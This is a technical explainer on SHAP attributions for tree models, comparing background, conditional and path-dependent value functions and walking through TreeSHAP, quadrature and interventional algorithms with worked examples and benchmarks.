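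| Model | Background: A, B | Conditional: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| B | 0, 0.50 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| A and B | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

The background attributions differ only because the models give different outputs for (0,1) and (1,0), inputs that never occur. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) makes the general point that a model can match the true function perfectly on real data and still have Shapley values very different from that function's.

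Someone could exploit this deliberately. The same paper describes work from 2020 on models that base their predictions for real people entirely on a sensitive characteristic such as race. The owner of such a model can reduce the attribution for race to zero by changing how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs, without changing its decisions about real people. A model's behavior on unrealistic inputs can also distort explanations by accident. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of an image classifier that tends to label pictures with many black pixels as dogs. If the explainer blacks out pixels to make them absent, its explanation for a real photograph of a dog will partly reflect that tendency.

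This is a serious objection to using background SHAP to audit a model whose owner might want to mislead the auditor. It is less serious for a developer looking for faults in their own model, since strange behaviour on unusual inputs can be one of those faults.

Conditional SHAP has the opposite weakness. In the table above, it can't distinguish a model that uses A from one that uses B. If A is race and B is a neighbourhood code, an auditor may well need to know which one the model uses. But conditional SHAP can draw attention to a sensitive feature that the developers left out if other features act as proxies for it. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on US health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. Conditional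 SHAP still gave body mass index some of the credit because it is correlated with the other features. They add that a simple analysis of correlations could also find such proxies.

An intermediate option is to respect only the dependencies that are certain. *RelShap* (2026) considers a linear model in which one feature completely determines another, as a postcode might determine a city. Half of the credit that background SHAP gives to the determined feature moves to the feature that determines it. This is because the postcode is added before the city in half of all orders, and adding it also sets the city's value. The approach rules out impossible pairs without estimating every correlation in the data, but it still allows combinations that are possible but very unlikely.

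### Compared with whom?

Background SHAP also requires a choice of reference group, which can matter as much as the choice of value function. In the "A and B" example, suppose the reference group contains only the 50 rows with A = 1. The average output rises from 0.4 to 0.8, leaving only 0.2 to explain. A gets 0 because every reference row has the same value of A as the case, and B gets 0.2. Before, each feature got 0.30 for the same model and case.

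Chen and colleagues demonstrated this in their 2021 paper with a neural network that predicts death within fifteen years from health survey data. They explained its prediction for a 74-year-old man. When they compared him with the whole survey population, his age and sex had large attributions because the population included many younger people and many women. They then compared him only with older men. The attribution for sex disappeared, the one for age shrank, and the one for physical activity became much larger. Being active set him apart more in this group because older men are less active than the general population.

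Both explanations are correct. An epidemiologist would probably find the second more useful, since the man can't change his age or sex and already knows that older people die sooner. Chen and colleagues recommend grouping people by meaningful characteristics like these that they can't change, and using the person's own group as the reference. They tested this by replacing older men's features with the group's average values, in order of attribution, and found that the attributions based on older men predicted the changes in output better. The test favoured those attributions, because the replacement values came from the same group as the reference rows.

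A narrower reference group may also produce fewer impossible combinations, but it can hide the model's reliance on a feature. If the reference group contains only men, the attribution for sex will be zero for every man, however heavily the model relies on sex. An investigation of whether a lender treats men and women differently would therefore need a reference group with both.

A single baseline has the same problem in a more extreme form, since every feature that matches the baseline gets zero credit. Chen and colleagues explained an image classifier's prediction using an all-black image as the baseline, and the black parts got almost no credit, even where they looked important. Averaging over 1,000 training images instead gave those parts much more credit.

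Path-dependent SHAP always uses the training data as its reference, relying on the sample counts already stored in the trees. A hospital that wants to compare a patient with other patients of the same age has to use another version of SHAP.

### What speaks for each option

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that neither background nor conditional SHAP is best in general. Background SHAP is "true to the model" and conditional SHAP is "true to the data", so the choice should depend on whether the user wants to understand the model or the data. They tested each in a setting they expected to suit it.

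For the first test, they trained a logistic regression to predict default using data from LendingClub, a lending site. They ranked each applicant's features by attribution, then replaced up to ten of them, one at a time, with their average values. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the background ranking than with the conditional one, which sometimes wasted a step on a feature with little influence on the model. This result is nearly inevitable, because in a linear model the background attribution is exactly the change from setting a feature to its average. Still, the test is relevant to a declined applicant, who might reasonably ask which inputs contributed most to the refusal.

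The second test was meant to find which genes affect the response to a cancer drug. Chen, Janizek and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional SHAP found more of the 40 genes than background SHAP because it gave credit to genes that the lasso had dropped in favour of correlated ones.

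They got similarly good results by applying background SHAP to an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights across correlated features. Fitting it took seconds, whereas the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. Someone who wants to learn about the data may therefore do better to change the model than the value function. Neither test used trees, but a random forest might share some of this advantage, because its random choice of candidate features gives each member of a correlated group a chance to appear.

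Background SHAP is the best starting point for most work on tree ensembles. It gives zero to features the model doesn't use, gives identical attributions to models with identical outputs, and lets the user choose the comparison. However, its attributions describe changes to the model's inputs, and changing something in a person's life may change several inputs at once.

Conditional SHAP is more suitable when the model is mainly used to study the data, or when its behaviour on unrealistic inputs might be misleading. The main difficulty is estimation, because every coalition needs its own conditional distribution and 20 features have about a million coalitions. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) introduced two methods, one that trains a model to fill in realistic values and one that learns the value function directly. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation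 Models* (2026) uses models pre-trained on tables of data. These methods may reduce the estimation error, but users often can't tell how much remains. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that two existing software packages for conditional importance don't provide confidence intervals with established guarantees.

A single baseline is the natural choice for a question about two particular cases, such as why one applicant got a loan and another didn't. It requires no averaging, and the reader can see exactly what is being compared. It is usually too arbitrary to represent a whole population.

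The reasons to use path-dependent SHAP are mostly practical. It is fast and needs no data beyond the trees, which helps when privacy rules or lost files make the training data unavailable. If the features are close to independent, its attributions will be close to those of the other methods. With strongly correlated features, its attributions depend partly on the order of the splits, and the method is hard to justify if suitable background data is available.

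Many people use path-dependent SHAP without having chosen it. According to SHAP's documentation, the tree explainer has, since version 0.47, used background SHAP if the user supplies background data and path-dependent SHAP if not. Two analysts with the same model and library version can therefore get different attributions because only one of them supplied background data.

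## Computing attributions from the counts stored in the trees

Several algorithms compute path-dependent SHAP from the training counts stored in the trees, and they all give the same attributions apart from rounding. These attributions are exact only for the path-dependent value function, so they still depend on the order of the splits.

### One path, one order

Saabas's older method, which credits each change in the average output along the path to the feature tested there, uses the same counts. Lundberg and colleagues rewrote it in terms of coalitions. If a node on the path splits on feature i, and P is the set of features tested above it, the node gives i a credit of

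v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)

A feature's Saabas value is the sum of the changes in the tree's expected output at the nodes on the input's path that split on that feature. SHAP averages such changes over every possible order of the features, not just the order in which the tree splits on them.

The order of the tests in a tree can greatly change the credit Saabas gives each feature. Suppose a tree tests ten independent yes/no features one after another and outputs 1 only if all of them equal 1. Each feature equals 1 in half of the rows. For a row where all ten equal 1, the average output starts at 1/1,024 and doubles with each test, so the first test raises it by about 0.001 and the last raises it from 0.5 to 1. Saabas therefore gives the last feature 512 times as much credit as the first, although all ten have the same role. SHAP gives each of them about 0.1.

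Lundberg and colleagues found this bias in trees that compute "and" functions. They considered it especially troubling because training picks the splits near the root first, so the features there are probably the most important. The bias can also favor the feature at the root. If a tree outputs 1 when either of two such features equals 1, a row where both equal 1 reaches a leaf right after the root split. Saabas gives 0.25 to the feature at the root and nothing to the other, while SHAP gives each 0.125.

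Some of the bias averages out over many trees. Lundberg and colleagues proved that for yes/no features, Saabas values converge to SHAP values in an infinite ensemble of fully grown trees with random splits, because every feature order appears equally often. Real training algorithms choose splits to reduce error, so some orders are much more common.

### The direct calculation

A short recursive procedure computes v(S) for one coalition. It starts at the root, follows the explained row's branch at splits on present features, averages both branches at splits on absent ones, and returns the value of each leaf it reaches. One run may visit every leaf, and the Shapley formula uses the result for every coalition. For T trees with up to L leaves each and d features, the running time is O(TLd2ᵈ), meaning that it grows no faster than TLd2ᵈ, ignoring constant factors.

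A tree's output is a sum over its leaves, where each leaf contributes its value if the row reaches it and 0 otherwise. Because Shapley values are linear, we can calculate attributions for each leaf separately and add them up. Only the features tested on the way to a leaf affect its contribution, so a path that tests ten features involves only 1,024 coalitions, however many features the dataset has.

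### One leaf by hand

Suppose the explained row reaches a leaf that holds the value 8. On the path to that leaf, a split on A keeps half of the rows and a split on B keeps a quarter of those. Each absent feature multiplies the leaf's value by the share of rows that its branch keeps.

| Coalition | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8 × ½ × ¼ | 1 |
| A only | 8 × 1 × ¼ | 2 |
| B only | 8 × ½ × 1 | 4 |
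| Both | 8 × 1 × 1 | 8 |

A adds 1 if it joins first and 4 if it joins second, so its attribution is the average, 2.5. B adds 3 if it joins first and 6 if it joins second, so its attribution is 4.5, which is higher than A's because fewer rows pass B's split. The two attributions sum to 7, the full rise from 1 to 8.

If every other leaf held 0, these would be the attributions for the whole tree. For that tree, Saabas would assign 1 to A and 6 to B. If the tree tested B first, with the same shares, Saabas would assign 4 to A and 3 to B.

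Leaves that the row doesn't reach also affect its attributions. For another row that satisfies the condition on A but not the one on B, the four outputs are 1, 2, 0 and 0, so A gets 0.5 and B gets −1.5. B's attribution is negative because its value rules out a leaf with a high output. An algorithm therefore has to visit all the leaves.

*Linear TreeShap* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) writes the calculation more simply. Adding A to a coalition always doubles the leaf's output, and adding B always multiplies it by 4. Each feature has a factor q, which is one divided by its share of the rows, or 0 if the row being explained fails the feature's condition. The output for a coalition is the output with no features present multiplied by the factors of the coalition's features. If a path tests income twice and keeps half of the rows each time, income has a single factor of 4, because it is either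 present at both splits or absent at both.

### How TreeSHAP avoids listing the coalitions

A leaf with three features shows where TreeSHAP saves time. If we add a split on C that keeps half of the rows and give the leaf a value of 16, the factors are 2 for A, 4 for B and 2 for C, and the output with no features present is again 1.

A's attribution depends on the coalitions of B and C. Their outputs are 1 with neither, 4 with B, 2 with C and 8 with both. Coalitions of the same size have the same Shapley weight, so the outputs of "B only" and "C only" can go into one total, 6. The totals for sizes 0, 1 and 2 are 1, 6 and 8, and the weights are ⅓, ⅙ and ⅓. Adding A doubles each output, so it adds an amount equal to the output itself:

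⅓ × 1 + ⅙ × 6 + ⅓ × 8 = 4

C also gets 4, by the same calculation, and B gets 7. The three add up to 15, the rise from 1 to 16.

The main idea of TreeSHAP is to keep one total for each coalition size. A single total for all coalitions would not be enough, because different sizes have different weights. Tracking every coalition separately would require far too many numbers, since a path with 20 features has about a million coalitions but only 21 sizes.

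TreeSHAP updates the list as it moves down the tree. The list starts as 1 and becomes 1, 4 after B. Each coalition can then either leave out C or include it, and including it doubles the output, so the list becomes 1, 4 + 2, 8.

Every feature needs a list that leaves it out. TreeSHAP doesn't build each of these from the beginning. It makes one list with all the features, which here is 1, 8, 20, 16, and then removes one feature at a time. To remove A, whose factor is 2, it keeps the 1, then computes 8 − 2 × 1 = 6 and 20 − 2 × 6 = 8, which gives back 1, 6, 8. It uses the same removal step when a path tests a feature for a second time, so that the feature doesn't count twice. (The published algorithm also works the Shapley weights into the totals as it goes, but the principle is the same.)

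If the tree has depth D, a list has at most D + 1 entries, so removing one feature takes about D steps. Each leaf has up to D features to remove, which takes about D² steps per leaf and O(TLD²) for the ensemble. The algorithm needs O(D² + d) memory. Lundberg and colleagues checked it against the direct calculation on thousands of random models with fewer than 15 features.

They also estimated how long it would take to get similar results by sampling coalitions for a kidney disease model with 333 features. The random error had to be below 1% of the tenth-largest feature impact. Explaining the whole dataset would have taken almost two days of processor time, and computing interactions between pairs of features would have taken more than three years.

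### The same attributions from an integral

Another way to derive the attributions for the two-feature leaf is to suppose that each feature joins the coalition at a random time between 0 and 1, independently of the others. Every order is then equally likely, so a feature's average contribution is its Shapley value.

If A joins at time p, B has already joined with probability p. The average output just before A joins is therefore (1 − p) × 1 + p × 4, or 1 + 3p. A doubles the output, so it adds 1 + 3p on average. Averaging over all possible values of p gives

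∫₀¹ (1 + 3p) dp = 1 + 1.5 = 2.5

If B joins at time p, the average output before it is 1 + p. B multiplies this by 4, so it adds 3(1 + p), and the average over p is 4.5. These are the same attributions as before. For any leaf, the formula is

φᵢ = v(∅) × (qᵢ − 1) × ∫₀¹ ∏ (1 − p + p qⱼ) dp

where the product runs over the other features on the path. The identity behind it goes back to work by Guillermo Owen in 1972. It replaces the sum over coalitions with the integral of a polynomial in a single variable.

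*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) computes the integral with Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard technique that evaluates a function at a few chosen points and takes a weighted sum. With n points, it is exact for any polynomial of degree up to 2n − 1. The two-feature leaf needs only one point, p = ½, where A's polynomial equals 2.5 and B's equals 4.5.

For A in the three-feature leaf, the polynomial is (1 + 3p)(1 + p), which has degree 2 and needs two points. These are about 0.211 and 0.789, where the polynomial equals 1.979 and 6.021. The two points have equal weights, so the result is the average of these values, 4, which matches the result from the list of sizes.

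A path with k different features needs k/2 points, rounded up. Wettenstein and colleagues always use eight, which gives exact results for paths with up to 16 different features. With more features the result is approximate, but in their experiments the error was too small to appear in the 32-bit numbers the software returns. Because the number of points is fixed, the work at each node no longer grows with the depth of the tree.

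### Interaction values

In the two-feature leaf, B adds 3 to the output when A is absent and 6 when A is present. The difference of 3 is the joint term, the part of the output that requires both features. The four outputs give the same value, 8 − 2 − 4 + 1 = 3.

Lundberg and colleagues introduced SHAP interaction values to show such terms separately. The shap library returns them as a square table for each prediction, with half of each joint term in each of the pair's two cells:

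| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.5 |
| B | 1.5 | 3 |

The diagonal cells hold the main effects, 1 for A and 3 for B. Each row adds up to the feature's ordinary attribution, 2.5 or 4.5, and the whole table adds up to 7. Each off-diagonal cell holds only half of the interaction between A and B. The formula in Wettenstein and colleagues' paper gives the full 3 for the pair, so interaction values from different sources can differ by a factor of two.

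With more features, the joint term for i and j is a weighted average, over every coalition S of the other features, of

v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

A feature's main effect is its attribution minus its off-diagonal cells. This isn't always the effect of the feature on its own. In the three-feature leaf, A alone raises the output from 1 to 2, but its main effect is 0.5 because 3 units of the output require all three features together. Each pair's joint term includes half of these 3 units, which adds up to 4.5 units across the three pairs, so the main effects have to be lower to keep the total correct.

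A single attribution per feature does not show this. A model that always adds 2.5 for A and 4.5 for B would have the same attributions as the two-feature leaf, but making A absent would lower that model's output by 2.5, whereas it lowers the leaf's output by 4, from 8 to 4. Correct attributions can therefore mislead someone who wants to know what would happen if one feature changed.

In Lundberg and colleagues' model of mortality in the US population, the attribution for blood pressure ranged from 0.2 to 0.6 on the log-hazard scale among people with a systolic blood pressure of 180. The ordinary attributions couldn't explain this spread. Interaction values showed that most of it came from age, because high blood pressure raised the predicted risk more in younger people.

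Computing interactions with TreeSHAP multiplies the running time by roughly the number of features, because the algorithm runs twice for each feature, once with that feature always present and once with it always absent, and compares the results. With quadrature, each interaction is another integral of the same kind, but the polynomial has a lower degree because two features drop out of the product instead of one. In the two-feature leaf, no factors remain in the product, so the joint term is (2 − 1) × (4 − 1) = 3.

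### Faster versions of TreeSHAP

Other researchers have reduced the cost of TreeSHAP in several ways. Jilei Yang's FastTreeSHAP comes in two versions. Version 1 does the same calculation with less repeated work. Version 2 prepares results for every possible coalition on every path and then looks them up for each row. That can save time when there are many rows and the trees are shallow, but the stored tables double in size with each extra level of depth. (Woodelf, a newer algorithm, also has a preparation step whose cost is exponential in depth.)

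GPUTreeShap, by Rory Mitchell, Eibe Frank and Geoffrey Holmes, runs the TreeSHAP calculation on a graphics processor. It treats each path from the root to a leaf as a separate task and packs tasks together to keep all the processor's parallel threads in use.

Linear TreeShap removes one factor of D from the running time. Yu and colleagues treat the totals for each size as the coefficients of a polynomial, so 1, 6, 8 becomes 1 + 6y + 8y². They add the polynomials of many leaves and apply the Shapley weights once to the sum, rather than once per leaf.

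Leaves at different depths have lists of different lengths, so the algorithm extends the shorter lists to the same length before summing them. It can do this by adding null players to a leaf, which makes the leaf's list longer without changing the other features' attributions. For A in the two-feature leaf, the list 1, 4 has weights of ½ each and gives 2.5. With a null player, the list becomes 1, 5, 4, and the weights ⅓, ⅙ and ⅓ again give 2.5.

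TreeSHAP-IQ, by Maximilian Muschalik and colleagues, extends the polynomial method to interactions among any number of features. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) introduces TreeGrad-Shap, which evaluates the integral by quadrature, with as many points as the tree needs for an exact result.

For ordinary attributions, Quadrature-TreeSHAP is algebraically the same as TreeGrad-Shap, as Wettenstein and colleagues acknowledge. They added the extension to interactions, the fixed set of eight points and much faster code. When they compared Python versions on nine models, Quadrature-TreeSHAP was 2.15 to 2.67 times as fast as TreeGrad-Shap. It was faster even on models for which TreeGrad-Shap used only three or four points, so the speedup in that comparison can't come from using fewer points.

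The table below gives the computational complexity of explaining one row with one tree, ignoring constant factors. As before, L is the number of leaves, D the depth, d the number of features in the dataset and k the largest number of different features on a path. For interactions, s is the number of features in each group. A dash means the published comparisons give no figure.

| Method | Time | Memory | Numerical stability |
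|---|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP | LD² | D² + d | Breaks down in deep trees |
| FastTreeSHAP v1 | LD², with less repeated work | D² + d | Breaks down in deep trees |
| FastTreeSHAP v2 | LD, after a preparation step of LD2ᴰ | L2ᴰ | Practical only for shallow trees |
| GPUTreeShap | LD², shared among GPU threads | – | Doesn't support depths above 32 |
| Linear TreeShap | LD | D² + d | Worst of the group |
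| TreeSHAP-IQ | LD × the number of ways to choose s − 1 of d − 1 features | – | Breaks down in deep trees |
| TreeGrad-Shap | Lk/2 | L for each evaluation point | Stable, but products can become too small to store in deep trees |
| Quadrature-TreeSHAP | L, with eight points | D + d for ordinary attributions | Stable in published tests |

### Why deep trees cause errors

All of these methods are mathematically equivalent, but their results can differ because computers store each number with a limited number of digits, and some methods magnify the rounding errors.

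TreeSHAP risks numerical error when it removes features from the list. Going from 1, 8, 20, 16 back to 1, 6, 8 requires a series of subtractions, each using the result of the one before. Subtracting two large, nearly equal numbers cancels most of the correct digits and leaves the rounding error. The totals can become very large in deep trees. With 40 features on a path, for example, there are about 138 billion coalitions of size 20.

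Wettenstein and colleagues tested this with models trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing in which each of the 784 pixels is a feature. They increased the maximum depth of the trees and measured how far the sum of the attributions was from the correct total. TreeSHAP became unstable beyond depth 32. Quadrature remained accurate; six points gave acceptable results, and using more than eight brought no practical improvement. At any point between 0 and 1, all the terms in the product are positive, so quadrature can multiply them without cancellation.

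Linear TreeShap has a more serious problem. To save time, it stores each polynomial as its values at a set of points, then recovers the weighted sum of the coefficients using a Vandermonde matrix, which contains powers of those points. When the polynomials have high degree, small errors in the stored values become large errors in the result. Li and colleagues found that its error could be 10¹⁵ times as large as that of TreeGrad-Shap. They also tried a different matrix, which reduced the errors, but in deep trees some numbers were too small to store.

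*QuadraSHAP* contains the most striking evidence. The paper introduces another quadrature method and tests it on random forests that classify short texts. Four of the five forests had trees of depth 100. This table gives the time to explain one row from one of the four, a forest that classifies texts by emotion, and the typical size of the error in the total across the depth-100 forests:

| Method | Time per row | Error in the total |
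|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP | 341 ms | about 10⁹ |
| FastTreeSHAP v1 | 326 ms | about 10⁹ |
| TreeSHAP-IQ, in the shapiq library | 1,650 ms | about 10³⁰ |
| Linear TreeShap | 43 ms | 10¹⁸⁶ to 10²⁷¹ |
| QuadraSHAP | 11 ms | at most 10⁻¹³ |

The forests output probabilities, which can't exceed 1, so an error of a billion makes the attributions meaningless. TreeSHAP didn't have this problem in the remaining forest, which had a maximum depth of 20.

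Most boosted models are too shallow for this to matter, since XGBoost's default maximum depth is 6. Random forests are at greater risk because scikit-learn doesn't limit the depth of their trees by default. The shap library's automatic check of the total should catch errors this large, so a failed check on a deep forest is a reason to investigate before turning the check off.

### Speed in practice

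Wettenstein and colleagues compared their method with XGBoost's existing TreeSHAP code on 12 models. They used four datasets: Adult (census records), CalHousing (house prices in California), CovType (types of forest cover) and Fashion-MNIST. For each dataset they trained a small model with trees of depth 6, a large one with depth 16, and a "sparse" one whose trees had at most 512 leaves but could grow much deeper. These are some of the results on an ordinary processor, in seconds:

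| Model | Depth | Attributions for 1,000 rows: TreeSHAP | Quadrature | Interactions for 100 rows: TreeSHAP | Quadrature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalHousing, small | 6 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.018 | 0.004 |
| Adult, large | 16 | 7.8 | 1.3 | 32.5 | 2.4 |
| CovType, large | 16 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 2.8 | 0.05 |
| Fashion-MNIST, large | 16 | 51.8 | 5.6 | over 600 | 12.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, sparse | 52 | 8.3 | 0.8 | over 600 | 3.4 |

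Computing ordinary attributions was 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as before across all 12 models, with a median of 3.84. The speedup hardly matters for the small models, because TreeSHAP already explained 1,000 rows in less than a twentieth of a second. Pairwise interactions gained more, running 3.8 to 58 times as fast on the ten models that TreeSHAP could finish within ten minutes.

On a graphics processor, quadrature computed ordinary attributions faster than GPUTreeShap for all 11 models that GPUTreeShap could handle. It computed interactions faster for eight of the 11 and slower for three, taking more than twice as long for two of those three.

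On a single row of the sparse CovType model, Python code for quadrature was 12 times as fast as TreeSHAP-IQ for pairs of features and about 1,200 times as fast for groups of six. Few people need interactions among six features, but those who do can now compute them for models where this used to be impractical.

Eight points give exact results when no path has more than 16 different features, which was true of ten of the 12 models. Only the sparse CovType model, with up to 18 features on a path, and the sparse Fashion-MNIST model, with up to 48, provide evidence that eight points are enough above that limit. The stability experiment on Fashion-MNIST is therefore the most important evidence for very deep trees.

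XGBoost (2026) adopted Quadrature-TreeSHAP in version 3.3.0, released on 17 June, to improve speed and numerical stability. Users call the same functions as before. The change also benefits users of the shap library, because shap passes path-dependent explanations of XGBoost models to XGBoost's own code. It doesn't affect scikit-learn forests, which shap explains with its own version of TreeSHAP. In version 3.4.0, released in August, XGBoost (2026) extended the range of tree depths that the GPU code handles and fixed a fault in SHAP on a newer type of Nvidia processor.

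### QuadraSHAP's benchmarks

For trees, QuadraSHAP evaluates the same polynomials as TreeGrad-Shap and Quadrature-TreeSHAP. The main differences are that it also applies to other models whose output is a product, or a sum of products, of one term per feature, and that it can calculate how many quadrature points will keep the error below a tolerance the user sets in advance. It doesn't yet compute interactions.

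On an ordinary processor, QuadraSHAP was faster than the older algorithms in every test. On the five text forests, it was 7 to 30 times as fast as TreeSHAP and 1.1 to 3.8 times as fast as Linear TreeShap. The comparison with Linear TreeShap matters little for the four deep forests, where that method's attributions were useless.

The GPU tests compared QuadraSHAP directly with the new code in XGBoost 3.4.1. They covered six models, each with batches of 1, 10 and 64 rows. QuadraSHAP was faster in 17 of the 18 cases, by a factor of about 5.5 on average. The largest difference came from a single tree with 16,384 leaves, where ten rows took 2 milliseconds with QuadraSHAP and 122 with XGBoost.

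These differences come from the software rather than the mathematics. When both programs used eight points, QuadraSHAP was still about five times as fast on average. It prepares the trees once and keeps them on the graphics processor, while XGBoost prepares and transfers them again for each request. The timings left out QuadraSHAP's one-time preparation but included XGBoost's repeated work. This comparison is fair for a service that explains a few predictions at a time, but less fair for someone who explains a whole dataset in one request.

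The models in these tests were also unlike most ensembles in use. Four of the six were single trees, and the other two were forests of only 32 trees. With the largest batch, QuadraSHAP and XGBoost took almost the same time on one forest (1.43 and 1.46 milliseconds), and XGBoost was faster on the other (1.54 against 2.12 milliseconds). For a typical boosted model with hundreds of small trees and thousands of rows to explain, there is little reason to expect QuadraSHAP to be much faster than XGBoost's built-in code. QuadraSHAP is more useful for deep random forests, where TreeSHAP can fail and XGBoost's new code cannot be used.

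## Computing attributions against a background dataset

The algorithms described so far use the training counts stored in the trees. Background SHAP uses rows of data instead and averages the single-baseline attributions for those rows. An exact algorithm therefore needs to handle only one explained row and one background row at a time.

Lundberg and colleagues published such an algorithm alongside TreeSHAP, but without a full proof that it was correct. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022) provides a full proof, which also shows why the calculation is so simple.

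### Two rows and one leaf

For each coalition, the model runs on a mixed row that takes the present features from the explained row and the absent ones from the background row. The mixed row reaches a particular leaf if it passes every split on the path to that leaf. A row passes a split if its value for the split's feature leads towards the leaf, and fails it otherwise.

| Explained row | Background row | To reach the leaf |
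|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | The feature can be present or absent |
| Passes | Fails | The feature must be present |
| Fails | Passes | The feature must be absent |
| Fails | Fails | Impossible |

Mixed rows also cannot reach the leaf if one split on its path requires a feature to be present and another requires it to be absent. Suppose the path tests for an age over 30 and then for an age under 50. If the explained person is 60 and the background person is 20, a mixed row's age is either 60, which fails the second test, or 20, which fails the first.

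Nadel and Wettenstein (2025), in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, give the example of a leaf with the value 4:

| Test on the path | Explained row | Background row | To reach the leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age under 55 | 35, passes | 60, fails | Age must be present |
| Blood sugar at least 75 | 60, fails | 80, passes | Sugar must be absent |
| Cholesterol under 210 | 200, passes | 180, passes | Either |

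The leaf adds 4 to the output if age is present and sugar is absent, and 0 otherwise. Cholesterol makes no difference, so there are four coalitions to check:

| Coalition | Mixed row | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Age 60, sugar 80 | 0 |
| Age only | Age 35, sugar 80 | 4 |
| Sugar only | Age 60, sugar 60 | 0 |
| Both | Age 35, sugar 60 | 0 |

Age adds 4 if it joins first and 0 if it joins second, so on average its attribution is 2. Sugar adds 0 if it joins first and subtracts 4 if it joins second, so its attribution is −2. The two attributions sum to zero because neither the explained row nor the background row reaches this leaf. A leaf that neither row reaches can therefore still affect the explanation.

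### The formula for any leaf

Suppose that a leaf holds the value w, that a features must be present and that b features must be absent. Each feature that must be present gets

w × (a − 1)! b! / (a + b)!

and each feature that must be absent gets

−w × a! (b − 1)! / (a + b)!

Every other feature gets zero. In the example, a and b are both 1, so both fractions are ½ and the attributions are 2 and −2.

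The proof starts by dropping the features that can be either present or absent, since null players don't affect other players' Shapley values. Of the coalitions of the remaining a + b features, only the one with all a required features and none of the b excluded features reaches the leaf.

When features are added in a random order, a required feature changes the output only if it comes after the other a − 1 required features and before all b excluded ones. This happens in (a − 1)! b! of the (a + b)! possible orders, and the output then rises from 0 to w. An excluded feature changes the output only if it comes after all the required ones and before the other excluded ones, in which case the output falls from w to 0.

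If a leaf holds 12 and is reached only when age and income are present and sugar is absent, age and income get 2 each and sugar gets −4. If the explained row reaches the leaf and the background row doesn't, no feature has to be absent (b = 0), and the a features that must be present share the leaf's value w equally.

Unlike path-dependent TreeSHAP, this calculation needs no totals for each coalition size, and it avoids the subtractions that cause errors in deep trees.

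Interaction values have similar closed formulas. For age and sugar in the example, the joint term is 0 − 4 − 0 + 0 = −4. According to Nadel and Wettenstein, the shap library doesn't compute interactions for background SHAP, but their own software does. The tree explainer in shapiq also computes them, exactly and for groups of any size.

### Finding the leaves that matter

The algorithm doesn't have to check every leaf. It starts at the root with two empty lists, one for features that must be present and one for features that must be absent. At each split there are three possibilities:

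- If both rows take the same branch, the algorithm follows that branch and leaves the lists unchanged.
- If the rows take different branches and the feature is on neither list, the algorithm explores both branches. It lists the feature as present on the explained row's branch and as absent on the background row's branch.
- If the rows take different branches and the feature is already on a list, the algorithm follows the explained row for a feature listed as present and the background row for one listed as absent.

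The algorithm visits only the leaves that a mixed row could reach, and at each one it applies the formula using the lengths of the two lists. The shap library's code saves more time by passing contributions back up the tree instead of updating every feature at every leaf, so the work for one pair of rows grows only with the number of nodes.

Laberge and Pequignot also adapted the algorithm to categories stored as several 0-or-1 columns, so that all the columns join a coalition together.

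### The cost of comparing every pair

To explain a prediction from a whole ensemble, the algorithm repeats this process for every tree and every background row. With m background rows, the attribution for feature i is

φᵢ = (1/m) × Σ (i's attribution in one tree against one background row)

where the sum runs over all the trees and all the background rows.

Explaining n rows takes n × m passes through each tree. With 1,000 explained rows and 100 background rows, that is 100,000 passes, which a computer can do quickly. With three million explained rows and five million background rows, it is about 15 trillion. (Quadrature-TreeSHAP doesn't help here, because XGBoost uses it with the training counts.)

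### Counting patterns instead of rows

Most of these passes repeat the same calculation. The attributions from a leaf depend only on which tests each row passes, so background rows that pass the same tests give the same result. A path with three tests has only eight possible combinations of results, even if the background dataset has millions of rows.

Suppose that everyone in a background dataset passes the cholesterol test in the example, and that the other two tests divide them as follows. For the same explained row, which passes the age test and fails the sugar test, the leaf gives these attributions:

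| Background rows | Share | Age gets | Sugar gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail the age test, pass the sugar test | 30% | 2 | −2 |
| Pass both tests | 20% | 0 | −4 |
| Fail the sugar test | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 0.6 | −1.4 |

The total is −0.8, which is correct because the explained row gets 0 from the leaf, while the background rows get an average of 20% × 4 = 0.8.

PLTreeShap, introduced in *Interventional SHAP Values and Interaction Values for Piecewise Linear Regression Trees* (Zern, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2023), sends each background row through the trees once and stores the share of rows with each pattern. It then uses those shares to explain each new row without going back to the background data, so the amount of computation depends on n + m rather than n × m. The method also handles trees whose leaves hold linear models instead of single numbers.

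Zern and colleagues tested PLTreeShap on seven datasets, using three-quarters of each as background data and explaining 100 other rows. For ordinary trees, PLTreeShap with all the background data was faster on six of the seven than the direct method with a sample of 1,000 background rows. On the seventh, which had about 387,000 background rows, PLTreeShap took 215 seconds, while their version of the direct method took 14 seconds with the sample. At that rate, the direct method would have needed about an hour and a half for the full background dataset.

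Nadel and Wettenstein's algorithm, WOODELF, also groups the explained rows by pattern. For each leaf, it builds a table of the final attributions for every pattern an explained row could have. In the example, anyone who fails only the sugar test gets 0.6 for age and −1.4 for sugar from this leaf, whether they are 35 or 54. To explain a row, the algorithm then only has to find the row's pattern at each leaf and add up the stored numbers.

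WOODELF can also compute path-dependent SHAP by replacing the observed share of each pattern with a product of the training shares at the splits. The rest of the calculation stays the same.

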